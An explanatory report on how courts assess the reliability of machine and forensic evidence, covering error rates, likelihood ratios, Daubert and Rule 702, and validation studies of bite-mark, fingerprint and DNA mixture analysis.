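# Validating AI outputs used as evidence when operators go beyond the tested conditions

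## How a machine's output becomes evidence

Machine evidence is information produced by a device or program and used to settle a question of fact. Examples include a breath tester's alcohol reading, a list of photographs that resemble a suspect, and a number expressing how strongly a DNA sample points to one person. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the legal scholar Andrea Roth recounts that American judges were dealing with blood tests and a breath tester called the "Drunk-O-Meter" by the 1940s, and with the output of commercial tabulating machines by the 1960s. Courts now routinely admit the results of complex proprietary programs, some of which companies wrote specifically for litigation. Roth thinks this shift from human to mechanical proof has, on the whole, made fact finding more accurate and objective, but she worries that judges and juries often have no good way to tell when a particular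 result is wrong.

A developer designs the tool, and an operator gives it input, chooses its settings and reports its output. The opposing party, in a criminal case usually the defendant, has to find out whether the output is mistaken, often without access to the tool. A judge decides whether the evidence may be used, and a jury (or the judge, where there is no jury) decides how much weight to give it. According to Roth, mistakes can enter at design, at input or in operation, and machines also degrade on their own. Most operators are trusted operators, meaning people with authorised access and no wish to do harm, such as detectives, laboratory analysts and doctors. Their errors are easy to overlook because they act in good faith.

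Jurors tend to start with a high opinion of forensic work. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) describes a study that asked people how likely a forensic examiner is to err. The median answers ranged from one in 100,000 for document examination to one in 10 million for DNA. Koehler notes that scientific studies do not show that the rate at which competent DNA examiners wrongly match two different people is even as low as one in a million.

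### Three routes to a decision

An output can enter as an investigative lead, which is meant only to suggest where to look next. A detective runs a photograph through a search program, gets a name, and then looks for other evidence against that person. No judge has to approve the program first. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers that advised the White House, wrote in a footnote to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) that investigative methods need not meet the reliability standards of the Federal Rules of Evidence, though they should rest on sound science to avoid false accusations. Leads still matter a good deal. Reviews that PCAST cites found that DNA testing during investigations had cleared tens of thousands of suspects and had excluded 20 to 25 percent of initial suspects in sexual assault cases. A wrong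 output can also put someone under suspicion at this early stage.

A second way for a machine's output to become evidence is through an expert's testimony. A laboratory analyst uses a program to interpret a sample, forms an opinion and defends it in court, where the judge can examine the method and the opposing lawyer can question the analyst. This is the safest arrangement when the expert understands how the program reached its result. But Roth points out that an expert often acts as a "mere scrivener", reading out what the machine produced. The lawyer is then questioning someone who may know little about how the program could have made an error.

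Finally, a witness who did little more than operate the machine may introduce its output directly. Roth's example is the prosecution of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado for illegally re-entering the United States. He said officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. One officer testified that she had read her position from a GPS device and typed the coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a digital "tack" on the map north of the line. Lizarraga-Tirado objected that the tack was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as true. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected his objection. It conceded that a tack placed by hand would have been classic hearsay, but treated the automatic one as the product of a mechanical process, closer to physical evidence than to a statement. The tack's accuracy still depended heavily on the officer, since Google Earth would have marked the wrong spot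 if she had mistyped a digit.

Cross-examination, the traditional remedy for doubtful testimony, does little to test an output of this kind. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth argues that the rules give litigants too little opportunity to examine sources whose flaws questioning cannot expose. In *Human Confrontation*, Coleman (2026) sees algorithmic accusations as a threat to criminal defendants' constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. One proposed remedy, federal Rule 707, would apply the reliability test for experts to machine output offered without an expert. The law firm Proskauer reports in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the proposal went back for further study in June 2026.

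### How to measure whether a tool is right

Measuring a tool's accuracy requires ground truth, which is the known correct answer for each test case. Suppose a researcher runs the tool on 1,000 pairs of samples known to come from the same source and 1,000 pairs known to come from different sources. The tool reports a match for 950 of the same-source pairs, so its sensitivity, the share of same-source pairs it matches, is 95 percent. It also reports a match for 10 of the different-source pairs, so its false positive rate, the share of different-source pairs it wrongly matches, is 1 percent.

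Both figures depend on how similar two samples must be to count as a match. Many tools compute a similarity score and count the samples as a match when the score reaches a set value, called the decision threshold. PCAST explains that a matching rule that is too strict misses samples that share a source, while one that is too lax matches samples that do not. A false positive rate therefore applies only to the threshold at which it was measured, and an operator who lowers the threshold to get more candidates can no longer rely on the old rate.

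A measured error rate also depends on the test that produced it, which may have been small. A tool with a true false positive rate of roughly 1 in 9 would still produce no false positives in 25 comparisons about one time in twenty, which is why PCAST wants the upper confidence bound reported alongside the estimate. With 100 comparisons and no errors, the bound is still about 3 percent. The rate also depends on how inconclusive results are counted. PCAST imagines a method that, in 1,000 trials, returns 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false matches and no correct answers. Its error rate across all trials is 1 percent, although every definite answer was wrong. Since the evidence against a defendant will typically be a definite answer, PCAST says the false positive rate given to a jury should exclude inconclusive results.

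None of these figures is yet what a jury wants to know, namely how probable it is that the defendant is the source, given that the tool has declared a match. To get there one needs the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. For a tool that answers only yes or no, the likelihood ratio of a declared match is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, so the tool above, at 95 percent and 1 percent, has a ratio of 95. The ratio then multiplies whatever odds one had before the test:

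odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose a bloodstain came from one of 10,001 people, and nothing yet singles any of them out. Each person's prior odds of being the source are 1 to 10,000. A test then gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of one man being the source. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 10, so he has only about a 9 percent chance of being the source. Counting the expected matches gives the same answer. If the test always recognises the true source and wrongly matches one other person in 1,000, running it on all 10,001 people would yield one correct match and about ten false ones, and the man would be one of about eleven people who matched.

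"A thousand times more probable" means odds of a thousand to one against the man only if the odds were even to begin with, a condition that is easy to overlook. Being the source of a bloodstain is also not the same as being guilty. How to set the prior odds is disputed. PCAST reports that some statisticians would start from even odds when an analyst compares a sample with a single suspect, and from 1 to 100,000 when the match came from a search of 100,000 database entries. The same match can therefore carry different weight depending on how the suspect was found. Because of this dispute, and because many jurors may not follow the arithmetic, some commentators would rather give the jury the measured error rates and let it weigh them against the rest of the evidence. A juror who hears that the test errs once in 100 times, and that two witnesses put the defendant 1,000 miles away, can reasonably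 conclude that the test erred in this case.

### What a judge has to ask

The older American test for scientific evidence comes from a murder case, *Frye v. United States* (1923). The defence offered an expert who had measured the defendant's blood pressure during questioning, on the theory that lying takes a conscious effort that affects blood pressure. It also proposed to repeat the test in front of the jury. The trial judge refused both offers, and the appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that a technique must have gained "general acceptance" in the field to which it belongs. Under *Frye*, the judge mostly defers to the relevant experts, so the result depends heavily on who counts as one, because people who make their living from a technique are likely to accept it.

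For the federal courts the Supreme Court replaced that test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). General acceptance was no longer a precondition, and the trial judge now had to make sure that an expert's testimony rested on a reliable foundation. The Court named five things a judge might consider:

- whether anyone can test the technique, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
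- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards controlling how people use it
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

A technique can fail on one Daubert factor and still be admitted. Lawyers argue these matters at an admissibility hearing, often called a Daubert hearing. By PCAST's count in 2016, more than half of the states had rules that tracked key parts of the federal rules, while the others kept Frye or a variation of it.

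The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) now sets the federal standard for expert testimony. A witness must first qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side offering the testimony must then show that each of the following is more likely than not true: (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact; (b) the testimony rests on enough facts or data; (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods; and (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

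According to the committee notes printed with the rule, a judge must find only that the expert's opinion is reliable, which is a lower bar than finding it correct. The judge may also ask whether the expert has stretched an accepted premise to an unfounded conclusion. The notes cite *General Electric Co. v. Joiner*, a 1997 Supreme Court decision that allows a court to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. A tool with excellent test results can leave such a gap if the case at hand is very different from those it was tested on.

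Neither Daubert nor Rule 702 explains how a judge can recognise a reliable method, and two reports to the federal government addressed this problem. By then, DNA testing had exposed a series of wrongful convictions, many based partly on faulty forensic testimony. PCAST counted 342 exonerations, including 20 of people who had been sentenced to death. Congress commissioned the first study in 2005, and the National Research Council published it in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. Its committee of scientists, lawyers and forensic practitioners concluded that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently link evidence to a particular person or source. In 2015 President Obama asked PCAST what more science could contribute. PCAST's 2016 report defined scientific validity for methods that compare features, such as fingerprints,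 bite marks and DNA, and assessed several of these methods. It matched foundational validity to the requirement of reliable methods in Rule 702(c), and validity as applied to the requirement in 702(d) that those methods be used reliably. To establish foundational validity, it required empirical tests of accuracy under conditions appropriate to the intended use.

All of this concerns reliability, or whether the tool is right. Authenticity is a separate question of whether an item is what the party offering it claims, or a forgery. A DNA printout may be genuine, from the right laboratory and the right sample, and still be wrong. The law does not always keep reliability and authenticity apart. Rule 901(b)(9), a rule on authentication, refers to showing that a process or system "produces an accurate result", and the 2026 essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*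 discusses the criticism that this wording conflates the two. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) treated the reliability of AI output as a separate issue from deepfake audio and video, on which it expected to wait and see. This report sets forgery aside, since the harder cases here involve genuine output from a real tool, used honestly.

In the bloodstain example, the developer might have measured the false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 on large, clean samples at the standard settings. The tool's tested range includes those inputs and settings, along with the populations and tasks that the validation data cover. The analyst has a small, degraded sample and changes a setting to get a result from it. The error rate may stay the same. But if it rises to 1 in 100, and the tool still never misses a true source, the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to 100 and the odds that the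 man is the source fall from 1:10 to 1:100. The printout might look the same, and the analyst could truthfully testify that the tool had passed its tests. What does an error rate measured under some conditions prove when a trusted operator works under others?

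## Showing that a method works: bite marks and fingerprints

Someone has to measure a method's error rate before anyone can ask whether it carries over to new conditions. For most of the twentieth century, the examiners who compared bite marks and fingerprints for the courts had training, experience and a long record of acceptance by judges, but no reliable measure of how often they were wrong. Both methods depend heavily on human judgement, and the argument over how to test them produced the standards that scientists now also apply to forensic software.

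### What foundational validity requires

Foundational validity is empirical proof that a method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate enough for its intended use. PCAST gives each of these words a narrow meaning:

- **Repeatable:** with known probability, the same examiner gets the same result when analysing samples from the same sources.
- **Reproducible:** with known probability, different examiners get the same result on the same samples.
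- **Accurate:** with known probabilities, examiners get the right answer both when the samples share a source and when they do not.

The method need not be perfect, but someone must have measured these probabilities and found them good enough for the intended use. PCAST says the false positive rate should certainly be below 5 percent and, depending on the use, perhaps far below.

Agreement between examiners does not establish accuracy, since ten people who learned the same mistaken rule will all give the same wrong answer. But if half the examiners say that two samples match and half say they don't, half of them must be wrong, even if we don't know which half.

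How to test a method depends on how much judgement it involves. PCAST calls a method objective if its instructions are so exact that software, or people using little or no judgement, could follow them. Researchers can check each step of such a method separately. In a subjective method, the examiner decides which features matter and how much similarity is enough. Nobody can inspect that decision directly, so researchers have to run a black-box study, in which they give many examiners many problems with known ground truth and score only their conclusions, not their reasoning.

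PCAST sets six criteria for a study that is meant to establish foundational validity:

1. It uses many examiners and a large collection of known samples, which represent real cases in their quality and in the populations they come from.
2. Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with have any information about the right answers.
3. The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance and do not alter them after seeing the results.
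4. People with no stake in the outcome conduct or oversee the work.
5. Other scientists can examine the data, software and results.
6. Several studies by separate groups reach similar conclusions.

The criterion about representative samples matters because an error rate measures performance on the kinds of samples tested. Examiners who do well on clean, complete fingerprints may do much worse on smudged fragments. In an addendum replying to its critics, PCAST (2017) wrote that a study establishes a method's validity within the bounds defined by the study's test problems. Those bounds are the method's tested range.

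A study can use realistic samples and still make the task too easy. In a closed-set test, the true source is always among the candidates, so an examiner who picks the closest one will do well. In a real case, the true source may not be among them, because the suspect may be innocent. PCAST found that closed-set studies of firearms examination had underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than a hundredfold.

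### How much an error-free test proves

Suppose examiners make *n* independent comparisons of samples from different sources and never declare a false match. If the true false positive rate is *p*, each comparison has a probability of 1 − *p* of avoiding a false match, and the probability that all *n* avoid one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

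(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Comparisons without a false match | Upper 95% bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Except in the smallest studies, the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Ten examiners who each judge the same ten pairs produce 100 answers, but several of them could make the same mistake on one misleading pair, so an error-free result is weaker evidence than one from 100 different pairs.

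Inconclusive answers can make an error-free study look stronger than it is, just as they made a useless method look accurate in PCAST's example of 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches. If an examiner gives 90 inconclusive answers and 10 correct exclusions, the absence of false matches in 100 tests suggests an upper bound of 3 percent on the false-match rate. But only 10 of the answers were definite, and they support a bound of just 26 percent.

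### Why an untested match has no known weight

PCAST's case for testing runs roughly as follows:

1. An examiner who declares a match is reporting a measurement, namely that two samples are similar enough to count as coming from one source.
2. How much that should count depends on how often the method declares a match when the samples share a source, and how often it does so when they don't.
3. One can learn those rates only by trying the method on samples that have ground truth and resemble casework.
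4. So if nobody has done this, nobody knows how much a match should count.

Step 2 follows from the likelihood ratio, which needs both rates. PCAST illustrates the step with Judge John Potter's opinion in the early DNA case *U.S. v. Yee* (1991). Potter wrote that a jury that hears only that two patterns match cannot tell whether the pattern is as common as a picture with two eyes or as rare as the Mona Lisa.

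Practitioners mostly resist step 3, because they have made thousands of comparisons in real cases and think that record should count. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit relied on such a record when he testified that the bureau had an error rate of one in 11 million cases. The FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. As PCAST points out, he was assuming that every mistake had come to light. Casework seldom reveals the right answer, and a wrong identification that leads to a conviction may look like a success for decades. The FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield after the 2004 Madrid train bombing was unusual because Spanish authorities had the same print and could not confirm the match. To support a rate of one in 11 million by testing, the FBI would need about 33 million independent comparisons of prints known to come from different people,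 with no false matches.

Without measured accuracy, the weight of a match is unknown. PCAST sometimes overstates this by saying that such a match has "no probative value", when an untested method could turn out to be very good. Unknown weight is usually enough to challenge the evidence in court, because Rule 702 puts the burden on the party offering the expert, and a party that cannot say how often a method errs will struggle to show that it is reliable.

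### Bite marks

A bite-mark examiner first decides whether an injury is a human bite. The examiner then compares photographs or impressions of the injury with a suspect's teeth and judges whether those teeth could have made it. PCAST notes that the profession's standards do not define how much similarity is enough. In the 1990s, Mississippi juries convicted Levon Brooks and Kennedy Brewer of murdering two young girls in separate cases, largely on bite-mark testimony. Each man spent more than a decade in prison before DNA testing led to another man, who confessed to both murders.

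Defenders of bite-mark comparison traditionally argued that everyone's teeth are different. In a widely cited 1984 paper, researchers measured 12 features in each of 397 bites made in wax and put the chance that two bites would agree on all of them at less than one in six trillion. They assumed, without evidence, that the features varied independently. A later team compared 344 dental casts directly. If the features varied independently, the chance of finding even one five-tooth match among the casts would have been less than one in a million, but the team found 32. Skin also stretches, and in experiments with known biters the same teeth left different marks on different occasions.

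The American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies bite-mark analysts, tested agreement among its own members. It showed them photographs of 100 patterned injuries and asked whether there was enough evidence to say if each injury was a human bite, whether it was one, and whether they could make out distinct arches and tooth marks. The 38 examiners who finished agreed unanimously on the first question for only 4 photographs, and at least 90 percent of them agreed for only 20. Across all three questions, agreement reached 90 percent for only 8 photographs. The study did not ask examiners to decide whose teeth made the mark, which is harder.

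The few studies of that later step produced very high error rates:

- In 1975, two examiners tried to match photographs of bites in pigskin to the 24 volunteers who had made them. They got 28 percent of the photographs wrong when the bites were fresh and 84 percent wrong after 24 hours.
- In a 2001 study, ten certified examiners had an average false positive rate of about 16 percent, although the true biter was among the candidates in most of the tests.
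- In a 2010 study, certified examiners saw marks made by teeth that were not among the candidates, and declared a match to one of the candidates in 17 percent of cases.

In another 2001 study, three of the four bite marks came from criminal cases, and the researchers presumed that the convicted defendants were the biters. The wrongful convictions of Brooks and Brewer make it hard to accept a conviction as ground truth.

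*Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the field for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It found a lack of support for the field's three main premises: that human front teeth are unique to the individual, that skin records this uniqueness accurately, and that examiners can capture and interpret the marks accurately. NIST made only minor changes after public comment on the draft. A later form on NIST's website lists validity studies among the things forensic dentistry still needs, and the people who completed it knew of no such work under way. PCAST had already advised against spending much on trying to make the method valid, because it thought success was unlikely.

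Courts have not ruled out bite-mark evidence completely. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), part of a manual for federal judges, says that use of bite-mark analysis appears to be declining. The guide still covers it because parties continue to offer it as proof and because prisoners convicted on it will be challenging their convictions for years to come. It also says that many rulings on forensic comparison predate the critical reports of 2009 and 2016 and may not be consistent with them. A judge who relies on an old ruling to admit bite marks is therefore relying on a decision that predates most of the evidence about whether the method works. With false positive rates of around one in six in the better studies, it is difficult to see how a party could now satisfy Rule 702.

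### Fingerprints

A fingerprint examiner usually compares a latent print, the often smudged or partial mark left on an object, with a set of prints taken under controlled conditions. As late as 1984, a Justice Department publication called the method infallible. The first large study designed to measure its accuracy came in 2011, when FBI scientists and collaborators showed 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. The two prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in 224. To make the pairs from different fingers realistically hard, the researchers searched the FBI's database of 58 million records for each latent print and chose one of the closest prints from another finger.

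Examiners declared 6 false matches in 3,628 definite answers on different-source pairs. PCAST calculates the false positive rate as 0.17 percent, with an upper bound of 0.33 percent, or 1 in 306. Including the 455 inconclusive answers in the denominator lowers the rate to 0.15 percent, which the published paper rounds to 0.1. Examiners wrongly excluded the true source much more often, 7.5 percent of the time. About seven months later, 75 of the examiners judged some of the pairs again and made no false matches in 476 definite answers. By the formula above, that result allows for a rate of up to 0.63 percent, so it is consistent with the earlier one.

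The Miami-Dade police ran the other black-box study that PCAST accepted, and found a much higher rate of false matches. Examiners declared 42 false matches in 995 definite answers, a rate of 4.2 percent with an upper bound of 5.4 percent, or 1 in 18. The researchers had not used a large database to find look-alikes, which should have made the task easier. The researchers thought 35 of the 42 errors were probably clerical, and without those the rate would be 0.7 percent. PCAST objected to removing errors after seeing the results. A clerical error can also put the wrong name in a report, though a second examiner may be more likely to catch one.

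PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison is foundationally valid, provided that jurors hear about both studies and both upper bounds. That seems right, but a yes-or-no verdict hides differences in the evidence. The two measured rates differ by a factor of about 25, and the FBI study did not meet PCAST's own requirement of independence, since the FBI was testing its own discipline. Quigley-McBride and Blackall, in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, treat validity as a matter of degree, which suits the fingerprint evidence better.

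Judges accepted fingerprints long before any of these studies existed, but that history may no longer be enough. In August 2026, Criminal Legal News reported that the New Jersey Supreme Court had ordered a full hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence. The court held that the trial court still had to examine the method despite a century of judicial acceptance.

### Look-alikes from large databases

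Fingerprint databases have grown a great deal since the 2011 study, and a larger database is more likely to contain a stranger's print that closely resembles the one from the crime scene. Examiners call such a print a close non-match. Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022), in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, explain that search algorithms make the problem worse because they are designed to find the most similar prints on file. If the true source isn't in the database, the examiner receives a list of the other people's prints that look most like the one from the crime scene.

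Eldridge and colleagues collect several results on close non-matches. In one study, 158 experts judged five such pairs from a database of about 600 million fingerprint images, and the false positive rate was 2.2 percent. In another, a single pair misled 11 of 124 examiners. Chinese researchers gave the same pair to 29 experienced examiners, and 3 declared a match. When that pair later appeared in mandatory proficiency tests at 125 Chinese agencies, the false positive rate was 15.9 percent. For a new pair in those tests, the rate was 28.1 percent.

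The newest FBI black-box study is more reassuring. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 examiners on candidates drawn from the bureau's current and much larger database. According to To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, each examiner received 80 different-source pairs and 20 same-source pairs and did not know the proportions. The 14,224 answers broke down as follows:

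| Answer | Same-source pairs | Different-source pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had raised the rate of false matches. They suggest that precautions some agencies have adopted for these searches may be working.

These results can be reconciled with the Chinese ones, because the Chinese tests used pairs that examiners were especially likely to get wrong. Examiners had already made errors on one of the two in earlier studies. Hicklin and colleagues averaged over 151 different-source pairs, some of which were presumably much easier. For a defendant whose print happens to be a close non-match, the error rate is nearer to the Chinese rates, and nobody knows how often such pairs turn up in casework. Eldridge and colleagues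 add that training and proficiency tests rarely include close non-matches, so examiners have little chance to learn their own limits. Their remedy is a shared library of about 5,500 marks from 100 donors, each stored with the closest wrong candidates from police databases.

The average also hides differences between examiners. One participant made most of the false matches in the 2025 study, so the overall rate overstates how often most examiners err and greatly understates how often that participant does. No two examiners made the same false match, which suggests that an independent second opinion would catch many errors. The Justice Department proposed to PCAST that two examiners' error rates could be multiplied to get the rate at which both would err. This works only if their errors are independent, and the pair of prints that misled examiners in three separate studies is good evidence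 that they are not.

The 2025 figures also show how much the error rate depends on the disputed treatment of inconclusive answers. The false positive rate is 0.2 percent of all answers on different-source pairs, or about 0.3 percent of the definite ones. If one counts every inconclusive answer as a mistake, on the ground that the pair did have a right answer, the error rate on those pairs rises to about 13 percent. But declining to judge a poor print is often correct, and it implicates nobody. The likelihood ratio for a declared match is a little over 300 whether one uses all the answers or only the definite ones, as long as one calculates sensitivity and the false positive rate on the same basis. The ratio changes little because examiners left similar shares of same-source and different-source pairs undecided. If they had mostly been undecided about same-source pairs, the two calculations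 would have given different results.

The false positive rate is the share of different-source pairs that examiners wrongly declare a match, but it is easy to mistake for the share of declared matches that are wrong. NIJ, the Justice Department's research agency, made this mistake when it explained the 0.1 percent rate from 2011 by saying that examiners were wrong once in every 1,000 times they declared a match. In the 2025 study, the false positive rate was 0.2 percent, but examiners made roughly 1,770 correct matches and 23 false ones, so a little over 1 percent of the declared matches were wrong, about six times the false positive rate. That share depends on the study's mix of 80 different-source pairs to 20 same-source pairs, and a police department's mix may be very different.

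Software may eventually take over more of the comparison, as PCAST hoped. Biometric Update's *ELFT shows improvements in latent fingerprint biometrics accuracy* reports that the best algorithm in a NIST evaluation left the right print out of its top five candidates in only about 2 percent of searches. That rate covers only searches for people who are in the database, so it doesn't measure how often an examiner will accept a similar print from someone else when the right person is absent.

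### What practitioners say against the testing requirement

Many forensic examiners thought PCAST had undervalued what they know. Experience does help with fingerprints. In an Australian study that PCAST cites, 37 experts substantially outperformed 37 novices and made only 3 errors in 444 comparisons of similar prints from different people. The researchers could show this only because they tested both groups on prints whose sources were known. In bite-mark analysis, experience seems to have helped much less. When 15 Australian odontologists judged six injuries, those with more than 20 years of practice tended to disagree most about whether a mark came from human teeth. Bite-mark examiners seldom find out when they are wrong, so they have little chance to learn from experience.

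A committee of fingerprint specialists compared forensic science to medicine, where doctors often treat patients on judgement alone. PCAST replied that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no law requires a doctor's hunch to come from reliable principles and methods. Expert testimony must meet that requirement, and it may harm someone who has not consented to it.

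The prosecutors' association went further and, according to the National Academies, suggested that methods based on experience rather than science do not need validation studies. The Supreme Court held in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* that technical expertise must also be reliable, but it has never settled how a judge should assess a technique that is not scientific, which leaves some room for the association's position. Neither the association nor the other groups that wrote to PCAST, however, proposed another way to find out how often a subjective method is right. A second examiner's agreement mostly shows that the result is reproducible.

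The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA, 2016) also accused PCAST of bias. PCAST had insisted that people with no stake in the outcome should run validation studies, but the association said several PCAST members had a direct stake. This might be a reason to read PCAST's recommendations with care, but it hardly affects the error counts. Most of the fingerprint figures come from the FBI and a police department, which had no obvious motive to make examiners look bad.

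The Justice Department made a more specific complaint on the day PCAST published its report. The department said the report had overlooked numerous studies that seemed to meet PCAST's criteria, and that this omission discredited it as a thorough evaluation. PCAST asked for the studies. Twenty-six parties responded, citing more than 400 papers, the vast majority of which PCAST had already reviewed. None of the papers established the validity of bite-mark analysis. In December 2016 the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer.

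Fingerprint specialists had a better argument, that if only black-box studies counted, those studies would use up the limited research money and leave little for studying how examiners reach decisions or for developing objective methods. PCAST partly agreed. It thought that once good studies had established a subjective method's accuracy, as they had for fingerprints, more black-box testing would probably be less useful than work on an objective replacement. A field without such studies has to run them before its experts testify, or abandon its subjective method and develop an objective one.

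### Whether an explanation can replace a test

Some defenders of untested methods explain why the method must work. The theory of identification issued by the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, for example, allows an examiner to conclude that two marks came from the same tool when they are in "sufficient agreement", which it defines as similarity so great that it is practically impossible for a different tool to have made the mark. PCAST objected that this is circular, because it leaves the examiner to decide when another tool is practically impossible. Showing that objects are unique doesn't show that a method works either. Every shoe sole may be unique at some level of detail, but an examiner with a partial print in mud may still be unable to tell two soles apart.

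Software developers can offer much better explanations, since every step of a program can be read. Mark Perlin, who developed one of the leading programs for interpreting DNA mixtures, told PCAST that empirical testing was unnecessary because the mathematics of his likelihood ratios made it impossible for the program to implicate someone wrongly. John Buckleton, who developed a competing program, agreed that testing was needed, and PCAST sided with him. The mathematics of likelihood ratios is sound, but to calculate one, a program needs assumptions about how DNA behaves in a real sample, and if those are wrong, the result can be wrong too. Testing is needed to find out whether the assumptions hold for a particular kind of sample, because a proof can only show that the conclusion follows from them.

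Explanations are still useful, partly because no study can include every kind of sample. If researchers understand why examiners make mistakes, they can choose test samples likely to cause them, as Eldridge and colleagues did when they asked experts which areas of a finger tend to produce look-alikes. An explanation can also help a judge decide whether a case falls inside the tested range. Fingerprint researchers have found that error rates vary with the quality of the print, so PCAST wanted examiners to verify that the print in the case is similar in quality to those in the validation studies. It also wanted future studies to report separate error rates for different levels of quality. An examiner who has only an overall rate may know that a badly smudged print is riskier than average but cannot tell the jury by how much.

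## The conditions an error rate covers: DNA mixture software

An overall error rate is an average over whatever samples the researchers tested. Take some invented figures. A tool declares a false match in 0.2 percent of different-source comparisons when the samples are clear, and in 8.2 percent when they are degraded. The developer tests it on a set in which 10 percent of the samples are degraded, and a crime laboratory then uses it on casework in which 70 percent are. To get the overall rate, one multiplies the rate for each kind of sample by that kind's share of the total and adds the results:

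- test set: 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8.2% = 1.0%
- casework: 0.3 × 0.2% + 0.7 × 8.2% = 5.8%

The laboratory gets false matches almost six times as often as the developer did, even though the tool is the same and the developer measured the 1.0 percent honestly. If the tool recognises 95 percent of true matches on either kind of sample, the likelihood ratio for a declared match falls from 95 to about 16. An analyst who can see that a particular sample is degraded should use the 8.2 percent rate for degraded samples instead of either average, which lowers the ratio to about 12.

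Calculating the overall error rate requires a rate for every kind of sample. Suppose a tenth of the casework is of a kind that nobody has tested, and the error rate for the rest is 1.0 percent. No data support applying that rate to the untested samples, so their rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.9 to 10.9 percent.

A use is out of range if its inputs, settings, population or task differ from those covered by the tool's testing. The boundary can be hard to find. Laboratories have tested DNA mixture software far more heavily than most forensic tools, yet analysts and judges still disagree about which cases fall within its tested range.

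### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

A swab from a gun or a door handle often picks up DNA from several people, which analysts call a mixture. Probabilistic genotyping software calculates how strongly a mixture points to a particular person. Two leading programs are STRmix, which John Buckleton helped to develop, and TrueAllele, which comes from Mark Perlin's company Cybergenetics. Judge Curiel (2024), in *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz*, describes how the San Diego police laboratory uses STRmix. Together with a federal review by Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, the opinion gives a fairly clear picture of the process:

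1. The laboratory copies the DNA at a set of places on the genome, called loci, where people tend to differ. A machine then draws a chart of peaks. Each peak should represent an allele, which is one of the variants that people can have at that locus. Everyone has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent, and the two may be the same.
2. The analyst decides which peaks are real. Copying creates small false peaks, called stutter, beside the real ones. When there is little DNA, a real allele may not show up at all, which analysts call dropout.
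3. The analyst estimates how many people contributed and enters the number. Six real peaks at one locus, for example, mean at least three people.
4. The program runs through millions of possible combinations of profiles for that number of people and gives more weight to the combinations that better explain the peaks.
5. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, comparing the hypothesis that the suspect and some unknown people contributed with the hypothesis that all the contributors were unknown people.

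A made-up locus shows how the last step works. There are two contributors, and the larger one's profile is clear. For the smaller one, the program gives a weight of 0.9 to the suspect's pair of alleles, which 2 percent of the population have, and 0.1 to a different pair, which 8 percent have. The ratio at this locus is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.08) ≈ 35

The program then multiplies the ratios for all the loci. Even a ratio of 3 at each of 20 loci would give about 3.5 billion, so a faint trace on a gun can produce a very large combined ratio.

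The analyst's most important choice is usually the number of contributors, because the program considers only combinations with that many people. Stutter can make the count too high, and dropout can make it too low. Shared alleles can also make it too low, because two people with the same allele produce a single peak. STRmix will not run if there are more peaks than the chosen number of people could account for, but this check catches only the obvious undercounts.

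Curiel reports how often analysts misjudge the number of contributors to a DNA mixture. In a 2018 study that pooled 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories, analysts got the number right for 98 percent of the three-person mixtures but wrong for 64 percent of the five-person mixtures and all of the six-person ones. All the wrong counts for five- and six-person mixtures were too low. In a 2023 study of 134 analysts, only 5 percent gave the correct number for the five-person mixtures, and none settled on exactly six for the six-person mixture, though some gave a range that included six.

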